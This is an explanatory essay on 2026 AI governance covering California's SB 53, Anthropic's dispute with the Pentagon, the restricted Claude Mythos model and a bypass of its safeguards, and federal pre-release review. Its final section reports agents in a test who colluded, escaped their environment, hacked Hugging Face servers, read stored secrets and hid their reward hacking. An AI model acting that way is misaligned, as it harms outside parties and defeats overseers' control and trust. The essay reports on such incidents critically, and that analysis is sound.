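In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom agreed that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but he insisted that rules be based on evidence and on an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing. He had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous month. SB 1047 mostly addressed dangers that nobody had observed, so the dispute was partly about what could count as evidence of them.

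After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who ran an AI company and had publicly opposed SB 1047. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025), the group's draft report found the evidence on AI's use in cyberattacks and biological weapons inconclusive. The group still urged lawmakers to plan for risks that had not yet appeared, arguing that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

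This comparison works better for some AI risks than for others. Physicists could predict the effects of a nuclear explosion because they had a well-tested theory. Biologists know roughly what a dangerous pathogen could do, so the comparison is fair for weapons, even though how much a model helps is hard to measure. No comparable theory predicts when a model will escape human control.

The International AI Safety Report had already described this "evidence dilemma" in its January 2025 edition. The Assembly committee's paper quotes the report's warning that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities suddenly jumped. The report said that waiting is also a decision with risks, but it did not say that lawmakers should always act early.

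One way to compare those costs is to multiply the probability of a harm (p), its cost (L) and the fraction by which a state rule would reduce that probability (e). The rule is worth having if it costs less than p × L × e. For a known risk such as a faulty sepsis tool, hospitals can estimate all three numbers from their records. For AI help with biological weapons, L is clearly huge, but experts disagree about p. For a harm that nobody has imagined, even e is unknown, because nobody knows what a rule would need to prevent.

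People who want evidence first can therefore reasonably object to detailed rules against unknown risks. They can also point out that lawmakers have predicted AI badly so far. The EU had to add general-purpose models to a law it had already proposed, and Colorado replaced its first AI law before implementing it. A rule that misses the real danger still costs money, and it may lead people to think the problem has been dealt with.

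But the same uncertainty is a reason to adopt general rules, such as duties to report failures and keep a way to shut systems down. These are much less burdensome than stopping development, so they can be worth having even if p is small.

Most of the evidence is inside the companies, which choose what to test and what to publish. If the law lets them keep their results secret, demanding proof before regulating gives them a reason not to look very hard for risks. Li's group wanted to solve this with a policy of "trust but verify," including published safety tests, stronger standards for outside evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. Opponents can agree more easily on finding out how dangerous a model is than on what to do if it is dangerous. Dean Ball, a researcher who had welcomed the veto, called the group's draft a promising step, and Wiener welcomed it too.

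SB 53 follows most of this advice but postpones the harder decision about whether the state can restrict a model's use. Even if a quarterly summary showed that an internal model was learning to evade its monitors, SB 53 wouldn't let the state order the company to stop using it. The attorney general could seek a fine if the company had broken its own framework.

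## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use

Civilian AI laws do little to limit military use of frontier models. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, a contract barred the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, from using Anthropic's model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the department gave Anthropic three days to drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the government labeled the company a risk to national security.

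### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic had no general objection to military work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's existing uses of Claude. Amodei gave different reasons for refusing two other uses.

He argued against fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, mainly on the grounds of reliability. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually be critical to national defense. But he wrote that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

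A model that is accurate in tests can still make many mistakes when selecting targets in a war zone, because most of the objects it classifies there may be civilian. Suppose a drone passes over 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which belong to the enemy, and classifies 99 percent of each kind correctly. If it attacks every vehicle it classifies as enemy, it attacks 99 enemy vehicles and 99 civilian ones, so half of its attacks are mistakes. If a person reviewed each target and caught nine in ten of those mistakes, the drone would still attack about ten civilian vehicles.

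Amodei's argument against mass surveillance was mainly about values. The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could automatically combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life, across the whole population. Amodei called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and argued that where it was legal, this was only because the law had not caught up with AI.

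A better model would therefore weaken his objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen his objection to surveillance. Anthropic also has more authority on autonomous weapons than on surveillance, because it knows more than almost anyone about how Claude fails but has no special standing to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

Amodei's statement includes no error rates, so outsiders could not check his claim about reliability. The claim is consistent with the finding by Bengio and colleagues that no technique yet makes AI systems reliable enough for critical fields.

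### From a contract clause to a blacklisting

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed public account of the negotiations. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

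In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, began trading draft language in December. In January Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services.

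Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it didn't, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He publicly rejected the terms on February 26.

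The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Michael then wrote a four-page memo to justify the decision, calling Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable or alter Claude during a war. Two days after the date on that memo, he emailed Amodei about the contract and said, "I think we are very close here." That email makes it hard to believe that he seriously expected Anthropic to sabotage Claude.

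Anthropic had a lot to lose by refusing. It estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. Michael accused the company of exploiting the talks for publicity, and the refusal probably did win it some admirers. But refusing would be an expensive way to get good press, so it is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said.

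### What the designation does in law

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might be used to spy on or disable its systems. According to Amodei, the government had never applied the label to an American company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9 in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defense procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
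|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Among other things, "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude the supplier from contracts involving national security systems | Exclude the supplier's products from the department's supply chain |
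| Result for Anthropic | A California court set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | An appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, 2026 |

Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement both went beyond Section 3252, which does not let the secretary keep a company out of other agencies or stop defense contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The formal letter that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

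The US District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. It found that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts and cannot change or shut down a model once the military has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public. It added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

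The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges under the 2018 law, was much more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the second designation, citing the risk of judges managing how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

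Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the 2018 law applies regardless of intent. It reasoned that although Anthropic might be unable to alter a deployed model, it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. The two courts applied different laws and also disagreed about why the government acted.

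Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November, so Anthropic entered December with one designation set aside and the other still in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since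 2018.

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon has a good argument that does not depend on sabotage. Voters can replace a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can remove the head of a private company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. case. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials accountable to the public must decide how to conduct a war. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology puts operations at risk even if it does not intend to sabotage them.

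Michael described two incidents that made this a practical concern. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing incoming missiles could hardly wait for an answer. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. News reports linked this to the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

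The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Its policy already requires human judgment over the use of force. On this view, the only effect of Anthropic's limits was to give a supplier a veto.

Anthropic replied that it was not asking for a veto. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions," and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He offered to help the military switch suppliers if it wanted to. He also said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two limits had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

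If the Pentagon had no plans for either use, agreeing to the limits would have restricted it little at first. But it would have conceded that suppliers may set such limits, and the next supplier might have chosen worse ones. Anthropic had reason to want more than a statement of intent, which a later secretary could abandon without telling anyone. The two sides seem to have disagreed more about who could change the rules later than about what the military would do in 2026.

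Both sides also cited AI's unpredictability. Amodei gave it as a reason to keep Claude from choosing targets. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas treated it as grounds for the Pentagon to distrust Claude, saying that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The concern is fair, but it applies to every frontier model, so it can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only the company that had warned about it.

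### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While Anthropic faced its deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI wrote an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided." They asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight," as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

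More than 200 people had signed the open letter by February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget soon counted over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google employees. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* gave the highest count, nearly 1,000. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Google's Gemini models.

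The signatories thought the Pentagon was playing the companies against each other. Several companies might prefer to refuse a demand, but one that refuses alone loses the contract to a rival, so they all give in if each expects the others to. According to the passage quoted by Reece (2026), this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand," so the employees tried to make their position public. That can help companies that want to refuse but are afraid to do so alone, though it does much less to restrain a company that would rather have the contract.

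OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer," which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just gained business that his company was losing. Under Hegseth's January order, OpenAI presumably also had to accept "any lawful use," and Google would face the same requirement in any new contract. Whether OpenAI met the signatories' demand depends on what its safety layer can prevent and whether the Pentagon can have it removed.

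The dispute may also discourage future warnings. Thirty-eight employees from major AI companies told the California court in a brief that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could be misused. Fortune (2026) called the brief an unusual show of solidarity between rivals. The employees' concern is reasonable, because a supplier that warns the military about what its model cannot safely do must now consider whether the military will treat the warning as disloyalty.

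### The rules on autonomous weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last overhauled in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Developers must test these weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most new ones before development and again before the military uses them.

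The directive addresses part of Anthropic's concern about reliability, because a model that failed realistic tests should not pass the reviews. But it does not ban fully autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. "Appropriate" could mean that a commander decides where and when to launch a drone, and the drone selects the targets. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy, the department's leaders can change it without approval from Congress.

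No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, after a week of UN-backed talks in Geneva, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not decide whether it would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

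The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could focus on what it lacked. The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 pause letter, complained that governments had settled for more talk while the weapons "enable atrocities." The agreement at least sets a deadline, but the countries building these weapons can still reject the drafters' text.

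Neither the directive nor the Geneva talks deal with domestic surveillance. Nor do the White House's voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities.

### Can a supplier's contract stand in for law?

A contract can set limits much faster than a legislature or a UN conference can, and the supplier may know about weaknesses that officials have not yet discovered. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was a bit like a crane maker's load limit, which warns that the crane could collapse under too much weight but leaves the customer to decide what to build.

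But Anthropic could not enforce its limits. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it would probably have learned of a violation only if an official or contractor reported it. The limits also applied only when the military used Claude. The Pentagon could turn to a supplier with looser terms, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's help. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that insists on its terms may also lose more than the contract in dispute.

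Even terms that worked perfectly would leave important public decisions to whoever ran the company. Amodei refused to support mass surveillance, but another executive might allow it for a higher price, or refuse to support a war that most voters favored. The Pentagon is right that this is a poor way to govern an army. Its alternative, "any lawful use," would protect people only from uses that the law prohibits.

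Congress could require independent tests of reliability before any model selects targets. In the drone example, a rule requiring 99 percent accuracy would allow a weapon even if half its attacks were mistakes. A better rule would limit the share of attacks that hit the wrong target, measured in conditions close to real combat. Tests would still miss some failures because enemies will try tricks the testers never imagined, so the law should also require a way to call off an attack and limit where and for how long a weapon can operate.

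Anthropic's main fear about AI surveillance was that it would work, so testing cannot settle the issue. Congress would have to decide whether the government may buy Americans' personal records in bulk and use AI to combine them. Until it does, a contract for "any lawful use" lets the Pentagon do whatever the current gaps in the law allow.

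## Claude Mythos: a developer restricts its own model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not be available to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organizations, for defending computer systems. Outside tests have since supported much of what Anthropic claimed, though critics had suspected a marketing stunt. Within four months, the Trump administration had drawn up a voluntary review of new models and forced a model of the same class as Mythos off the market for more than two weeks.

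### What the tests found

To break into a computer through faulty software, an attacker has to find a flaw, called a vulnerability, and then build an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Few people can do either well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, although automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times.

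Outsiders could not check most of this in April because Anthropic withheld the details of unrepaired flaws to avoid helping attackers. It described some flaws that developers had already repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash reveals nothing about the document, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company had them in April.

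*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it thought would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, and also completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed.

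Nobody was defending these simulated networks, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say how the model would do against good defenses.

### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, which began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic later expanded the group to several hundred, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

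The same search for flaws can help attackers or defenders. If a developer finds a flaw first and fixes it, an attacker with an equally good model can no longer exploit it. But if both get the model at the same time, the attacker may need only one unfixed flaw, while the defender has to find the flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders time, but did not expect the advantage to last. In May, its researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that models of this level would become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

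The head start did less for organizations outside the program. A small hospital would benefit only after its suppliers had fixed their products and it had installed the updates.

No rule required Anthropic to take these steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, says that the company's own scaling policy did not require the restriction, and it rates the catastrophic risks covered by that policy as low. California's SB 53 did not require it either. Anthropic deserves credit for going beyond its obligations, but a competitor could have put a similar model on sale.

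### The charge of hype

Skeptics had a precedent in GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a small version, warning that people could use the full model to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had called the delay an experiment in responsible publication, but many people remembered it as publicity about a danger that never materialized. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, helped create the model.

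Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, quoted a skeptic in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden." The skeptic complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know how much people had helped it. Marcus added that AI does not need to be generally intelligent to do harm. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin answered "50/50."

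The most thorough test of the charge is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June. It assesses exploiting flaws separately from finding them, and reaches different conclusions about the two skills.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, though the estimate is rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some skeptics considered just as good, was two or three months ahead. Some skeptics had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others had relied on benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

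Harder tests show a wider gap between the models. One test, ExploitGym, gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Academics led the design of the benchmark, but Anthropic ran these trials itself.

The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But these organizations were probably also searching much harder, partly with Anthropic's free credits. If an older model finds one serious flaw per $10,000 spent, raising the budget from $100,000 to $350,000 could raise the number found from 10 to 35, a 250 percent increase, without any improvement in the model.

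The best natural experiment comes from curl, a widely used piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools had. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and compared the model to elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. That could still matter a lot, because people have to check whatever a model reports.

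Anthropic was therefore right about exploits, but it may have exaggerated how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. The comparison with GPT-2 is weak because OpenAI was predicting what people might do with its model, while Anthropic could point to flaws that developers had confirmed and fixed.

The restriction may still have been good advertising, and it cost Anthropic less than it might seem. The company gave up some sales, but it planned to charge participants once their credits ran out, and nine weeks later it began selling a public version at twice the price of its Opus models.

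### A public version goes on sale, and off again

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it ran on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to organizations that already had access to Mythos Preview. The two differed in their safeguards. When a user of Fable 5 made a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

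Smaller AI systems called classifiers flag requests as risky. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the limit would still be far from anything dangerous. This annoyed some legitimate users, including security workers. Anthropic also acknowledged that no safeguard could stop every attempt to bypass it.

Three days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The ban included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

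The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every other model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could do the same. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also causes more refusals of harmless requests. On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

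Many people in the industry thought the order made no sense. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, but called it "simply cartoonish." Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, also quotes a less sympathetic cybersecurity researcher, Peter Girnus, who wrote of Anthropic, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." Girnus thought the company had invited the order by describing its product as a weapon.

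The order looks excessive on the public evidence, but nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Officials had just heard that someone could get around the safeguards on a model that its maker had recently considered too dangerous to sell, and the industry had no agreed way to tell a trivial bypass from a serious one. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first of these, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

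Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### How federal review developed

The government had begun taking more interest in unreleased models before Fable 5. On May 5 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in updated form. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, often on models whose developers had reduced or removed the safeguards. Testers need such versions to learn what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward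 safety* described the agreements as part of a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

The White House then considered going much further, with a draft executive order that would have required a 90-day review of models before release, The Next Web reported. President Trump rejected the draft on May 21, worried that it could weaken America's lead in AI. On June 2 he signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. It also set up a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

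Mythos Preview probably influenced this order a good deal. Like Project Glasswing, the order is mainly about cyberattacks and gives "trusted partners" early access so they can strengthen their defenses. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government as officials developed the approach. A company that convincingly demonstrates one danger can therefore shape policy around it. The order's review does not cover the risk that a model helps with biological weapons or escapes human control.

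The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, but it leaves separate legal powers, such as export controls, intact. Ten days later, the government used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had already asked whether officials might use the voluntary review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. Removing Fable 5 gave companies a strong reason to cooperate.

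They did so before the framework was ready. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and worked closely with the company before the model's debut on July 9. Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that month.

### What is known about the review

The White House finished the framework in August without publishing it. The order classifies the tests and the review threshold, but not the framework itself. In Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, an official said that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Much of what outsiders know therefore comes from the order and from people who spoke to reporters.

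| Question | What is known | What remains secret or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which models qualify? | Those with advanced hacking abilities; reportedly only closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk | The threshold is classified, and a source said "state-of-the-art" had no clear definition |
| Who decides? | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials | How the director weighs their advice |
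| How long does the government have? | Up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners | How finished the model must be; companies reportedly heard that it should be nearly ready to launch |
| Who else gets early access? | Partners that the developer and the government choose together | The list of partners |
| What if a model does badly? | The order creates no power to block it | Whether the framework sets out any consequences |

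A company whose model did badly could presumably strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or sell the model only to vetted customers. Or it could release the model anyway and risk another export order. Without published rules, neither the company nor the public can predict which results would lead the government to act.

It is reasonable to keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, and the answers might help attackers. These reasons don't apply to the review procedure, such as who conducts it and whether a company can appeal. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

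A review shortly before launch also comes late for risks from using the model inside the company. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The company had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. Under the framework, companies would reportedly have to limit their own employees' access to a model while the government examines it. That would help for up to 30 days, but a company may already have used a nearly finished model internally for weeks before the review begins.

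### What smaller developers object to

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the August deadline. The White House said it was talking to many more companies, and some smaller ones attended a meeting on August 4. But only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework, according to a source cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Smaller developers fear that the largest firms are shaping rules that will also affect everyone else's business.

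Their main commercial worry is that the framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Companies that work with these models do not know whether they could submit one for review, or what would happen if they did. Although the review is voluntary, customers such as banks might come to treat it as a seal of approval and prefer a closed model that the government has examined to an equally safe open one that could not get a review.

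Exclusion also benefits a small company, which avoids a possible 30-day delay and the cost of working with government testers. It is hard to say which effect will be larger while the rules are secret. Publishing the procedure and letting any developer request a review would address much of the complaint without revealing the classified tests.

The review also offers less protection because it leaves out open-weight models. Some of the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and Anthropic found in its own tests that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. If an open-weight model reaches the level of Mythos Preview, its developer will not be able to withdraw it as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, because people will already have their own copies.

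## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A review shortly before release cannot catch what a model does during testing, and OpenAI had never planned to release the model responsible for most of the attack. Researchers had long expected agents to cheat on tests, but the scale of the agents' cooperation surprised even the investigators.

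### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, the test on which Claude Mythos Preview had far outscored an older model. The company tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful internal research model without many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves.

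OpenAI meant these agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had been in contact with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

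The agents seem to have been trying to get a better test score. They could already produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack did not help them. Many agents recognized that they were going beyond their task, and the group tried to hide its cheating.

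The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

### What people had predicted and what surprised the investigators

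Researchers have known for years about this kind of cheating, which they call reward hacking. In its own account, OpenAI recalls a game-playing program that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. In May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that one focus of the job had been what would happen when models could cheat by hacking the systems around them. OpenAI therefore had reason to consider an escape possible.

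Cotra described the surprises in a personal account published after the investigation. Cotra had at first assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and wanted to steal the answers, but the records showed a large group that divided up the work. Cotra also had not expected that some agents would risk failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the others, or that the efforts at concealment would be so extensive.

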